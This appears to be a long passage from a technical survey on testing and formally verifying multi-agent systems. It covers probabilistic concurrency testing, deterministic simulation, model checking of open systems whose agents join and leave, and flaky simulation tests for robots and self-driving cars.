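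If most bugs need only a few events in the wrong order, a tester can look for them at random and calculate the chance of missing one. Burckhardt and colleagues designed probabilistic concurrency testing to do this. They define a bug's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. The faulty stock record has depth 2, because A must read before B writes, and B must write before A writes.

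The method gives each agent a random priority at the start and always runs the highest-priority agent that can proceed. To look for bugs of depth *d*, it also picks *d* − 1 steps at random, and at each of these it drops the running agent below all the agents that still have their starting priority. In the stock example, A might run first, read the record and then drop below B. B reads and writes, and when A resumes it overwrites B's update. Flipping a coin at each step to choose the next agent works badly, because a bug that requires one agent to finish 20 steps before another takes its first would appear only if the coin landed the same way 20 times in a row.

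Each run finds a given bug of depth *d* with a probability of at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

where *n* is the largest number of agents and *k* is the largest number of steps that all the agents take together. The *n* reflects the chance that the right agent starts with the lowest priority, and each *k* the chance that a change of priority falls at the right step.

For three agents with five steps each, *n* is 3 and *k* is 15. The guarantee is 1/3 for a bug of depth 1, 1/45 for depth 2 and 1/675 for depth 3. After 205 independent runs, the chance of having missed a given bug of depth 2 is below 1%. A fourth agent multiplies the number of orders by more than 15,000 but only lowers the guarantee for depth 2 from 1/45 to 1/80.

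Burckhardt and colleagues compared the method with heavy load and with random delays. The table gives the share of runs in which each approach triggered the bug.

| Program | Depth of bug | Heavy load | Random delays | Probabilistic testing, measured | Probabilistic testing, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.2% | 50% |
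| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

The measured rates for the deeper bugs are well above the guarantee, because there are often several ways to trigger the same bug in a program. The rate for Splash-Barnes is just below the guarantee, probably because the tool sometimes departs from the strict priorities so that a waiting thread doesn't block the whole program.

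The guarantee becomes weak for large programs. A test of the Firefox browser had 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, so each run is guaranteed only a 1 in 36 million chance of finding a bug of depth 2. The tool did find a previously unknown bug in Firefox and another in Internet Explorer, but it was searching at depth 1 both times. The method also doesn't vary the test's inputs, so it would never find the fault in the stock record if no test had two robots collecting the same drug.

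More recent work tries to choose promising orders by reasoning about the program. *REINS* (2026) describes an AI agent that steers thread scheduling this way. The agent found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and the developers have confirmed three of them. Most of the six depend on both the program's state and the order of events, so they hardly ever appear in ordinary runs.

### Ordering faults inside a Jason agent

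*Pitfalls of Jason Concurrency* (Fernández Díaz and two co-authors, 2019) works through examples of races between the activities of a single Jason agent. In one, an agent loads two files at the same time and counts them. For each file, it loads the file, reads the counter and writes back the counter plus one. These six steps can occur in 20 orders. In 12 of them, the agent reads the counter twice before writing to it either time, so it counts one file instead of two.

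This can happen even on a regular schedule. According to Jason's documentation, an agent's activities take turns by default, one step at a time. If both activities start together and the files take equally long to load, both activities will load, then both will read, then both will write, which is one of the bad orders. Marking the updating plan as "atomic" prevents this by making the agent finish the plan before doing anything else. However, another agent can still change a record that both agents use.

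Another example is an agent that gives other agents exclusive access to files. Its plan for granting access applies only if the file is free, but Jason's formal definition allows other activities to run between the agent checking this condition and starting the plan. The agent may therefore find a file free when one client requests it, grant it to a second client, and then grant it to the first as well. Jason's standard scheduler avoids the problem by starting a newly chosen plan at once, but a programmer can replace it with one that does not.

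The order of events can also make an agent lose a goal. Fernández Díaz and his co-authors describe an agent at the office that wants to go home and to read a book. Its only plan for reading applies at home. If it takes up the reading goal before it has left the office, no plan applies and it drops the goal. They argue that the agent should put the goal back in the queue and try again later, which Jason offers as an optional setting. They derived all these faults from the language's rules and small examples, and did not measure how often they occur in working systems.

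### Deterministic simulation testing

Engineers of distributed systems have gone further and put the whole system under one scheduler. In deterministic simulation testing, all the system's programs run inside a simulator that controls the clock, the network and the order of events. A single starting number, the seed, determines every random choice, including how long each message takes and which machine crashes, so the same seed always produces the same run. When a run fails, a developer can repeat it exactly and add logging without changing the timing.

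*Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) describes a simple version. The tester creates all the agents in a single thread and keeps a set of their unprocessed events. The test program repeatedly takes an event from the set and lets the relevant agent process it before taking the next. The program can choose any event in the set, so the tester can explore many orders and replay any that fail.

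Amazon uses the method for a database that spreads its work over many machines. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) credits another database, FoundationDB, with pioneering the method, and explains that engineers have to modify the code until it is fully deterministic. Amazon's simulator can lose, delay and reorder messages. The tests concentrate on how the system copes with errors because, in Amazon's experience, most bugs in complex distributed systems are in error-handling code. In support, *Aurora DSQL* cites *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems. Amazon's engineers also check the design with mathematical models beforehand, and once the database is deployed they deliberately cause faults in it under load to see whether it copes as the simulation predicted.

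Simulation also saves time, because the simulator can skip periods when nothing happens. The blockchain simulator in *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) simulates hours or days of system time in seconds or minutes. The spaceflight simulator in *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) can simulate several days of a mission in a few minutes.

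These are developers' accounts of their own tools, and the gains they describe are mainly in speed and repeatability. *Aurora DSQL* reports "much better test coverage" than on real infrastructure, but doesn't give a coverage figure or the number of bugs found. So there is good evidence that the method works in practice on large systems, but little from which to calculate how many faults it misses.

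Determinism is also easy to lose. The space-flight developers drew one extra random number at the end of each simulation and compared it across repeated runs. If the numbers differed, the runs had diverged. Their checks detected a divergence in December 2023, and they investigated it as a priority. Simulators of physical machines are harder to keep deterministic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the reasons such simulators can give different results for the same test. In one of its cases, the simulated environment was deterministic, but the lift controller under test used a randomised search to assign lifts. A fixed random seed can make that kind of search repeatable if the tester has access to the controller's code. It can also make simulated wheel slip repeatable, but it doesn't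 make the simulated slip realistic.

### Participants that the tester cannot run

Deterministic simulation requires every participant to run under the tester's scheduler. For probabilistic concurrency testing, the tester does not necessarily need the source code, since Burckhardt and colleagues' tool worked on compiled programs, including Internet Explorer, but does need a copy of the program to run. In an electronic marketplace, another firm's sales agent runs on that firm's server. A tester can delay messages to and from the agent, but cannot stop its clock or return it to an earlier state to see what it would have done if a message had come later.

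The tester can write a stand-in for the missing agent, but the results then depend on how well the stand-in matches it. A more cautious approach is to let the stand-in send any message at any time. This can show whether the tester's own programs stay safe whatever the missing agent does, which is easier to achieve with a protocol that tolerates any message order. It can't show whether the two firms will ever complete a sale, because the stand-in is also free to refuse every offer.

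The other firm could supply a compiled copy of its agent for testing. But it has reasons not to, since a competitor could use the copy to work out the lowest price the agent will accept.

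## What can be proved when agents join and leave

A tester cannot run another firm's agent, but an engineer can describe what the agent is able to do in a mathematical model of the system. A model-checking tool then determines whether every possible behaviour of the model satisfies a given property. If one does not, the tool can usually print a run that violates the property. When agents may join and leave, no tool can answer every such question, although tools have answered some in seconds.

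What can be proved depends partly on the kind of property. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that two robots are never in the narrow stretch of the corridor together. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting robot eventually gets through.

### Why the states multiply

A state is a snapshot of the whole model, including each agent's progress and memory and the condition of the environment. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and records the states it reaches, so that it explores each one only once. This takes much less work than running every order of events. Three agents with five steps each can interleave their steps in 756,756 ways, but if only their progress matters, the model has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 states.

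The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. If one robot can be in 10 states, two robots have 100 combined states and three have 1,000. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) reports that the leading tools of the time could handle about 10¹⁵ states and beyond, because they describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. Fifteen of these robots would have 10¹⁵ combined states, even without doors, lifts or patients in the model.

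Identical agents make the problem smaller. If it doesn't matter which robot is in which state, the checker only needs to count how many robots are in each. Fifteen robots can be spread over 10 states in about 1.3 million ways, compared with 10¹⁵ if each robot is tracked individually. Most of the methods below use some form of this counting.

### Fixed, parameterised and open systems

A fixed system has a known number of agents. If each agent has finitely many states, so does the whole system, and a checker will always finish if it has enough time and memory. This holds even if the agents change whom they communicate with. Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021), in *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled production lines that recruit robots by broadcast and then coordinate each team on a private channel. They proved that the memory needed to check such a system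 grows only polynomially with the length of its description, although the number of states grows exponentially.

A parameterised system can have any number of agents, but that number stays the same throughout a run. The hospital might buy three robots or 300, and a proof has to cover every case. In an open system, the number changes during a run.

Many papers that offer results for "any number" of agents are about parameterised systems, where the number of agents is unbounded but fixed in each instance. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) explicitly distinguishes these from systems that agents can join and leave during a run. Recent theoretical papers also make this distinction, including *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026), which covers the fixed case.

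Checking every system size one by one would never end, so a tool needs an argument that covers all sizes at once. No such argument works for all parameterised systems, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always give the right answer in finite time. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) points out that this holds even for some very restricted classes of system.

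A small change to the rules can make the problem solvable, though. Roupin studied identical processes that share several counters. If a process can test whether a counter is zero, no algorithm can decide in general whether some number of processes allows one of them to reach a given state. Without that test, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. The same question about a single process is harder and can require an exponential amount of memory. With no limit on the number of processes, other processes can always raise a counter that is too low.

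### A formal model of joining and leaving

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) defines a model in which agents join and leave during a run. Each agent has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that determines which actions it may take in each state. Its next state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the other agents take at the same moment. Because this is a set, an agent can tell, for example, that another agent braked, but not how many did. The environment follows rules of the same form. All agents share one template, but the results also hold for any finite number of templates.

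A run starts with no agents. At each step, one of three things happens:

- The agents present and the environment act together.
- A new agent joins in its starting state, with an identity number that no agent has used before.
- An agent leaves, whatever state it is in.

Agents can join or leave at any moment. If a real system admits newcomers only at certain times, the engineer can model this by making new agents wait in their starting state until the others let them take part.

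Properties refer to all agents, however many there are, as in "for every two trains, they are never in the tunnel together". They can also refer to what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every reachable situation that looks the same to that agent. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) had earlier defined a different model of open systems and conditions under which a finite model can replace it. That work was purely theoretical, whereas Kouvaros and colleagues also built a tool.

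### Why no procedure works for every open system

Kouvaros and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable for their model. Their proof uses a lossy counter machine, a very simple program that stores whole numbers in a few counters. It can add one to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't. It is lossy because any counter may drop at any time for no reason. The proof shows that an open system can imitate any such machine:

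1. The environment represents the program, and its state records which instruction comes next.
2. The agents represent the numbers. If a counter holds 7, seven agents are in a state reserved for that counter.
3. To add one, the environment acts jointly with an agent that is not yet part of any counter. If there is none, it waits for one to join.
4. When an agent that is part of a counter leaves the system, the counter drops by one without any instruction. Departures therefore make the counters lossy.
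5. Before the program starts, the environment raises the counters by arbitrary amounts and jumps to an arbitrary instruction, so the runs of the open system cover every possible starting point.

The engineer can then ask whether every run of this open system eventually reaches a halting instruction. A procedure that could check all open systems would answer this for every lossy counter machine. But Mayr proved in 2003 that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it always halts from every starting point, so no procedure can check all open systems.

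This proof concerns a liveness property. Safety questions about lossy machines are easier. *Initial Limit Datalog* (2021) states that an algorithm can always decide whether such a machine can reach a given configuration. The worst case is still impractical. *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (2014) lists the problem of reaching a given state as Ackermann-hard, which means that the computation required can grow faster than any tower of exponentials. Related machines store messages in a channel that may lose them. *On Termination for Faulty Channel Machines* (2008) states that no algorithm can decide, for these machines, every property of the form "each request is eventually followed by a response".

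The proof therefore gives no reason to doubt that an engineer can prove that two robots never meet in the corridor, but it gives some reason to doubt that an engineer can prove that every robot will eventually get through.

### Classes that a tool can check

Kouvaros and colleagues found a class of open systems, which they call collective, for which a procedure always gives an answer. An agent in a collective system reacts to which actions occur in a round, but not to who takes them or how many agents do. Some methods that robot swarms use to agree on a choice work this way. The robots in the hospital corridor do not, because a robot must behave differently when it is the only one that wants to enter.

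The procedure turns the open system into a parameterised one by adding two states to the agent template, one for agents that have not joined yet and one for agents that have left. An open run in which 12 agents join at various times then corresponds to a run with 12 agents from the start, all initially in the first of these states. A property holds for the open system exactly when it holds for the new system for every number of agents, and an existing algorithm can decide this for collective systems.

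In an interleaved system, only one kind of action happens at a time. Either one agent acts alone, one agent acts jointly with the environment, or all the agents and the environment act together. Such systems can describe robots that take turns in a corridor, but the undecidability proof applies to these systems too. The tool therefore uses a procedure that may return "yes", "no" or no answer.

This procedure can use a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size settles the question for all larger ones. Suppose a run with 50 trains puts two of them in the tunnel together. Most of the other 48 probably played no part. If an engineer can prove that any such run can be cut down to three trains and still put two in the tunnel, then checking systems of one, two and three trains is enough. Early cutoff results concerned processes arranged in a ring, and *Tractable Verification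 of Model Transformations* (2026) describes how later researchers extended the idea to programs that create new threads as they run.

Some systems have no cutoff. When agents imitate a counter machine, a larger group can store a larger number, so there may always be a bigger system that does something new. Crowding can also rule out a small cutoff, since a model of deliveries per hour in the corridor would have to include the fifth robot.

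Allowing agents to join can also remove a cutoff that the closed system had. Kouvaros and colleagues proved that the cutoff still holds if newcomers can do nothing until the next step that all agents take together, and if that step puts them in the same state as agents already taking part. A designer can often meet both conditions by admitting newcomers only between the phases of a protocol.

### A train that leaves inside the tunnel

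Kouvaros and colleagues tested the procedure for interleaved systems on a railway tunnel that only one train may use at a time. The trains are the agents, and the signal controller is the environment. Each train is outside the tunnel, entering it or inside it. A train may approach only when the signal is green. The controller turns the signal red when a train enters and green again when the train reports that it has left.

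They checked three properties:

- If the signal is green, the tunnel is empty, and if a train is in the tunnel, the signal is red.
- Two trains are never in the tunnel together.
- Whenever the signal is red, it eventually turns green.

The tool confirmed the two safety properties for any number of trains, with trains joining and leaving at any time, but the liveness property failed. If a train enters the tunnel and then leaves the system, perhaps because its radio fails, it never reports its exit, so the signal stays red forever and no other train can pass.

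The model checker finds this fault because the model lets an agent leave in every state. A tester could also find it in one run, but would first have to think of switching off a train's radio in the tunnel.

In the published description, the same failure can also occur without a departure. A train in the tunnel is allowed to wait at every step, so it may never leave. To attribute the failure to departures alone, an engineer would have to assume that every train that stays in the system eventually drives out of the tunnel.

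Repairing the fault is harder than finding it. The controller could turn the signal green after ten minutes without a report, but it cannot tell whether the train has left or has stopped in the tunnel with a broken radio. The timeout would therefore restore liveness but might cause a collision. Sensors that count wheels at both ends of the tunnel would solve the problem, because the controller would no longer depend on a message from an agent that may disappear.

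The second test, for collective systems, involved any number of robots on a track with four positions. Each robot had to stop in a target area without entering a forbidden one, using a sensor that could be wrong by one position. All three properties held. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build on a desktop processor, while the tunnel model had 45 states and took 0.0023 seconds.

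### What undecidability does not rule out

The tunnel is an interleaved system, and the general problem is undecidable for such systems. The tool still settled all three questions about the tunnel. This is possible because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every system, not a proof about a particular one. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, but it is easy to prove that a loop which counts down from ten does.

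This reply is correct, but an engineer still needs to know how often a tool will give an answer, and two small examples cannot show that. It helps to know beforehand whether a system belongs to a class that a tool can handle, and later work has identified more such classes.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a tool that checks safety properties without cutoffs. The tool starts from a bad situation, such as two trains being in the tunnel at once, and works out which situations could lead there in one step, then which could lead to those, and so on. The system is unsafe if this search reaches an initial state, and safe if it runs out of new situations first. Each description mentions only a few agents and leaves the others open, so it applies to any number of agents. For interleaved systems, the tool's answer is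 always correct, and the search is certain to end if no rule compares the private data of different agents, which an engineer can check by reading the rules. The method can also represent agents that join and leave.

Felli and colleagues applied it to a tunnel used by priority trains and normal trains, and proved the tunnel safe for any number of each in 6.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop. With four copies of the template for normal trains, the check took 58 seconds. With six copies, the property was too long for the tool. The number of trains of each type was unlimited in every case, so the number of types made the check harder. This is a serious limitation for open systems, where every owner may bring a different type of agent.

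De Masellis and Goranko study systems where exact numbers matter, such as votes, markets and servers. Their agents have no private state, and what happens next depends only on how many agents take each action. The designer controls some agents but not others, and the number of each may change at every step. An algorithm can decide questions such as whether a commander with a given number of soldiers can hold a fortress indefinitely against at most 100 attackers, whatever the attackers do. The designer needs to know only which actions the attackers can take, not how they are programmed.

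### What recent tools can verify

Much of the recent progress concerns algorithms that let computers agree on a value or choose a leader even when some of the computers fail. In these algorithms, a participant usually waits for a certain number of messages before acting. With *n* participants, at most *t* of them faulty, it might act once *n* − *t* others have voted the same way. Many proofs hold even if the faulty participants behave arbitrarily, as long as they make up less than a third of the total.

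*TACO* (Eichler, Baumeister and colleagues, 2026) presents a maintained tool for this kind of algorithm, replacing an older, unmaintained one. The tool checks only safety properties. In principle, it always reaches an answer for the standard form of the model, but it may run forever on algorithms that reset their counts between rounds.

In *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026) allowed an unlimited number of rounds as well as any number of participants. They proved that the general problem is undecidable, then translated it into a form that an existing model checker accepts. They tried it on three agreement algorithms and on leader election in Raft, a protocol that many databases use, and the checker settled each property in under 15 seconds. When they weakened the algorithms,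 it found violations within seconds.

Eichler and Jacobs reduce the work by checking an algorithm in modules. Once the tool has verified a module, the engineer replaces it with a one-step summary, and the tool checks that the summary leaves out no possible outcome. For an agreement algorithm called king consensus, the published times add up to between six and seven seconds, compared with 41 seconds without this method. Only 0.03 seconds of that total is spent on the algorithm itself, and the rest is spent checking the modules and summaries. Engineers must write the summaries by hand.

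| System | Size of model | Number of agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tunnel (Kouvaros and colleagues) | 45 states | Changes during the run | 0.0023 s to build |
| Robots on a track (Kouvaros and colleagues) | 1.49 million states | Changes during the run | 30 s to build |
| Tunnel with two types of train (Felli and colleagues) | 2 train templates | Any number, fixed for the run | 6.7 s |
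| Raft leader election (Bertrand and colleagues) | 11 locations, 25 rules | Any number, fixed for the run | 1.8 s |
| Bracha's agreement algorithm (Bertrand and colleagues) | 12 locations, 31 rules | Any number, fixed for the run | 14 s for the slowest property |
| King consensus in one piece (Eichler and Jacobs) | 13 locations, 22 rules | Any number, fixed for the run | 41 s |

A location in the table is a point that a participant can reach in its program. These models are much smaller than working programs because they contain only the part of the algorithm that matters for agreement. Larger models can take much longer to verify. *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) describes an automatic verification tool, only one configuration of which verified all 17 protocols. Others ran for more than 24 hours on some protocols without finishing.

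The tools for agreement algorithms also assume that *n* stays fixed during a run. If servers join halfway through a vote, *n* − *t* changes, and participants may disagree about how many votes they need. The Raft result covers leader election but not changes in the group of servers. Kouvaros and colleagues' tool for fully open systems is still available, but its download page, Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, labels it experimental.

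### What the proofs assume

The proof holds only if every agent follows a template that the engineer has written down. If a train ignores red signals, the proof that two trains never share the tunnel no longer applies. The engineer can add a template for an agent that may take any action at any time, like the unrestricted stand-in for another firm's sales agent, but few useful properties of the tunnel would still hold. Agreement algorithms keep more of their properties because their designers built them to tolerate arbitrary behaviour from a minority of agents. The hospital's leased cleaning machine poses the same difficulty for a proof as for a test, unless its manufacturer publishes a description of what it can do.

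Kouvaros and colleagues also assume that only finitely many agents join in any one run, even if the run never ends. They argue that a physical system can have no more participants than somebody has built. That is reasonable for drones, but less so for software agents, which a marketplace might create for every purchase for as long as it operates. The assumption doesn't weaken proofs of safety properties, because a violation such as a collision happens after a finite time, when only finitely many agents can have joined. But it can hide failures of liveness, such as a buyer waiting forever because newcomers keep going first.

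The model must also match the implementation. The tunnel model omits braking distances and any delay between a train's entry and the signal change. Eichler and Jacobs call the need for a faithful model a major challenge, because a detailed model of a complex algorithm can become too large to understand or check. Runtime verification can detect some mismatches once the system is in use.

Proofs about the program itself avoid part of this problem. *Parameterized Verification of Deterministic MPI Programs* (2026) reports proofs for five C programs whose processes exchange messages through a standard library. The proofs hold for any number of processes and any input size, but the programmers had to add many annotations to the code, including descriptions of what each message may contain. In an open system, each owner would have to do this for their own agent and share the result with the others.

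## Experiments on testing robots and vehicles

The model of the railway tunnel left out braking distance and signal delay, which affect real trains. A physical agent has imperfect sensors, and its motors never carry out its program's commands exactly. Engineers usually test such agents in simulation first, because a simulated crash injures nobody. Experiments since 2016 have shown that software can generate useful simulated tests automatically. Other experiments have found that the same simulated test often passes on one run and fails on the next.

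### What a body adds

Sensor noise is only one source of variation. A motor that should drive a robot at 1 metre per second may drive it at only 0.99 when the battery is low. If a camera image takes a tenth of a second to process, a robot moving at about that speed travels 10 centimetres before it can react. Contact is harder to predict, since a robot that clips a trolley may push it, stop or spin, depending on the angle and on how well the robot's wheels grip the floor. These effects also change gradually as the robot wears.

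Suppose the hospital prevents head-on meetings with a controller that gives the narrow stretch to whichever robot requests it first. The other robot waits 20 seconds while the first one crosses. Robots A and B both drive at 1 metre per second, and A starts 12.00 metres from the stretch and B 12.05 metres from it, so A makes its request 0.05 seconds before B. After some months, A's wheels have worn from 150 to 148.5 millimetres across. Its program counts wheel turns, so A now drives 1% slower than the program assumes and takes 12.12 seconds to reach the stretch. B, which has newer wheels, now makes its request 0.07 seconds before A, so A has to wait.

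Each robot's arrival time also varies from run to run. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, A enters first in about 76% of runs with new wheels and about 16% with worn ones. A test that requires B to clear the stretch within 40 seconds passes only if B enters first, so its pass rate rises from about 24% to about 84% as the wheels wear, even though neither program has changed. A tester can measure the run-to-run variation by repeating the test, but a pass rate measured in January may be wrong by June because of wheel wear.

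### Simulated people as testers

Random inputs seldom take a robot far into a task it shares with a person, because the person has to do the right things in the right order. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) used goal-plan agents to simulate the person. The robot was BERT2, a humanoid torso that hands over the four legs of a table. The person asks for a leg, the robot holds one out, and the person says they are ready. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. The simulated sensors made errors, for example when the leg wobbled or something blocked the view.

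To generate a test, the researchers modelled the person, the sensors and the robot's code as agents. Another agent gave them beliefs, such as that the person wants two legs or is bored. The agents chose plans based on these beliefs, and the person's actions became the outline of a test. Another program filled in details such as timing and head position. The simulator then ran the test on the robot's real control code, 264 lines of Python, while monitors checked whether the requirements were met.

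The model had 38 possible beliefs, which could be combined into about 275 billion sets. In the first study, the researchers chose the sets by hand. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries choices and receives a reward for good ones. The reward depended on how many of the agents' plans a set of beliefs activated. After three hours, the program had learned sets that reached the same maximum code coverage as the hand-picked ones. The hand-picked tests had found one fault that the learned tests missed, a leg released too late, but it occurred in only one of 138 runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

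A third study, *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), compared the agents with two other ways of generating tests. One generated random sequences of the person's actions. The other used a model checker to produce a run for each of 91 situations that the researchers had specified in logic. Each method supplied 160 tests, and the table shows how many runs included each event.

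| Event | Random | Model checker | Goal-plan agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person requested four legs and was ready for at least one | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Robot took too long to release or discard a leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Robot did not release a leg in time to a person who was ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Robot did not decide in time to keep a leg from a person who was not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot closed its hand when the person was too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

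The agents' tests executed up to 92% of the code, and the agents took about 6 hours to build, compared with 10.5 hours for the model checker's automata. Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that the agents were the best at finding violations, because only their tests produced the violation in the fourth row. This is weak evidence, because if a fault appears in 2 of 160 runs on average, a suite of 160 tests will miss it by chance about 13% of the time. The random tests were also by far the best at exposing the danger to the person's hand, probably because a person who acts at random is more likely to leave a hand in the way.

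The study's other robot fetched food and checked the taps in a flat with a small dog. All three methods found that the robot exceeded its speed limit and that, when it collided with the dog, it fell over and could not get up. Together, the two studies suggest that simulated people are worth building when a fault appears only after a long sequence of cooperative steps. Random tests can find faults that don't require such a sequence, such as the collision with the dog.

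Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, applied the idea to road traffic. A simulated car drove along a straight road at 9 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavements. A useful test needed a pedestrian to step out far enough ahead for the car to stop, but near enough for it to have to react. In practice this meant a zone 9 metres long that began 12 metres in front of the car. The researchers ran each type of pedestrian 1,000 times. With three pedestrians per test, the results were:

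| Pedestrians' behaviour | Useful tests | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 23 |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 82 |
| Walk along the pavement and cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 86 |
| Same, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7% | 235 |

Most of the improvement over random movement came from a simple reaction to the car, and the more elaborate coordination produced fewer useful tests. The improvement shrank as the number of pedestrians rose towards 20, because in a crowd somebody usually steps into the zone anyway. The car in this experiment never braked or steered, so the percentages measure how often the pedestrians created a dangerous situation, and the experiment could not reveal any fault in how a car responds to one.

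### When the same test gives different results

All these counts depend on a simulator giving the same result when it repeats a test. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) checked this for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They ran each of six short scenarios 1,000 times and recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian ten times a second. The routes were fixed in advance and the tests used no self-driving software, so any variation came from the simulator or the computer it ran on. They accepted deviations of up to 1 centimetre.

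The table gives the largest standard deviation in any participant's position at any moment. The last column excludes everything after a collision and all runs in which the computer was using more than about 75% of its capacity.

| Scenario | All data | Restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
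| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A collision could even affect a vehicle not involved in it. In the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian, the other car's path began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore advise ending a test at the first collision. But testers could then not check how the other vehicles respond to a crash, which matters in a system of many agents.

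The researchers think the cause is probably the order of events again. A game engine divides its calculations among several threads, and a busy computer may run the threads in a different order each time. A different order can change how sums are rounded, whereas the same sums in the same order give the same result. When the researchers gave the simulator priority over other programs, the variation fell but did not disappear.

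Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of missing all three.

### What variation does to a verdict

A variation of a few centimetres changes a test's verdict only when the result is close to the limit. Suppose a test fails if a car passes within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian, and the gap varies with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. If the average gap is 2 metres, the test always passes. If it is 60 centimetres, the test fails in about 8% of runs. Test generators often search for situations that are only just dangerous, so they tend to produce the tests whose verdicts are most likely to change between runs.

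Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the program or the test. Results vary more when driving software reacts to what it sees, because a small difference in position can change its decision. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested an AI driving system on a benchmark of 220 short scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with one dangerous event. They found that 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky, and the rule against hitting other vehicles was among those with the most flaky results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But MetaDrive had no pedestrians, and the researchers used different driving software and scenarios with it, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

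Other studies report rates both within and outside this range. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found rates from 4% to 74% across set-ups and kinds of flakiness, according to the summary in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. No single rate applies to simulation in general. The 2022 project discarded its flaky tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but probably removes many of the borderline cases that testers most need.

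Some of the variation comes from the driving software. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, were not fully reproducible, and attributes this mainly to Apollo itself. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause to the timing of messages between Apollo's modules. The planning module, which chooses the car's path, always gives the same output for the same input, but the modules that feed it run at their own pace, so the planner may work from slightly older or newer messages each time. In one scenario, the car crashed in 4 of 20 runs and stopped safely behind the other vehicle in the remaining 16.

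Among 6,158 scenarios generated by automatic tools, Huai and colleagues found 187 in which collisions happened in some runs but not others. Their tool records the messages during a run, identifies which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds them to the planner again. It reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions every time, and took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the scenarios. This is a good way to debug a decision, but it does not show what would have happened next if the planner had decided differently, because the recorded traffic cannot react.

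*Delta Debugging* describes a method that shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and rerunning the rest to check that the same failure still occurs. The researchers tried it on a small rover, a robot arm and the lift controller mentioned earlier. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left less time for unrelated variation to build up.

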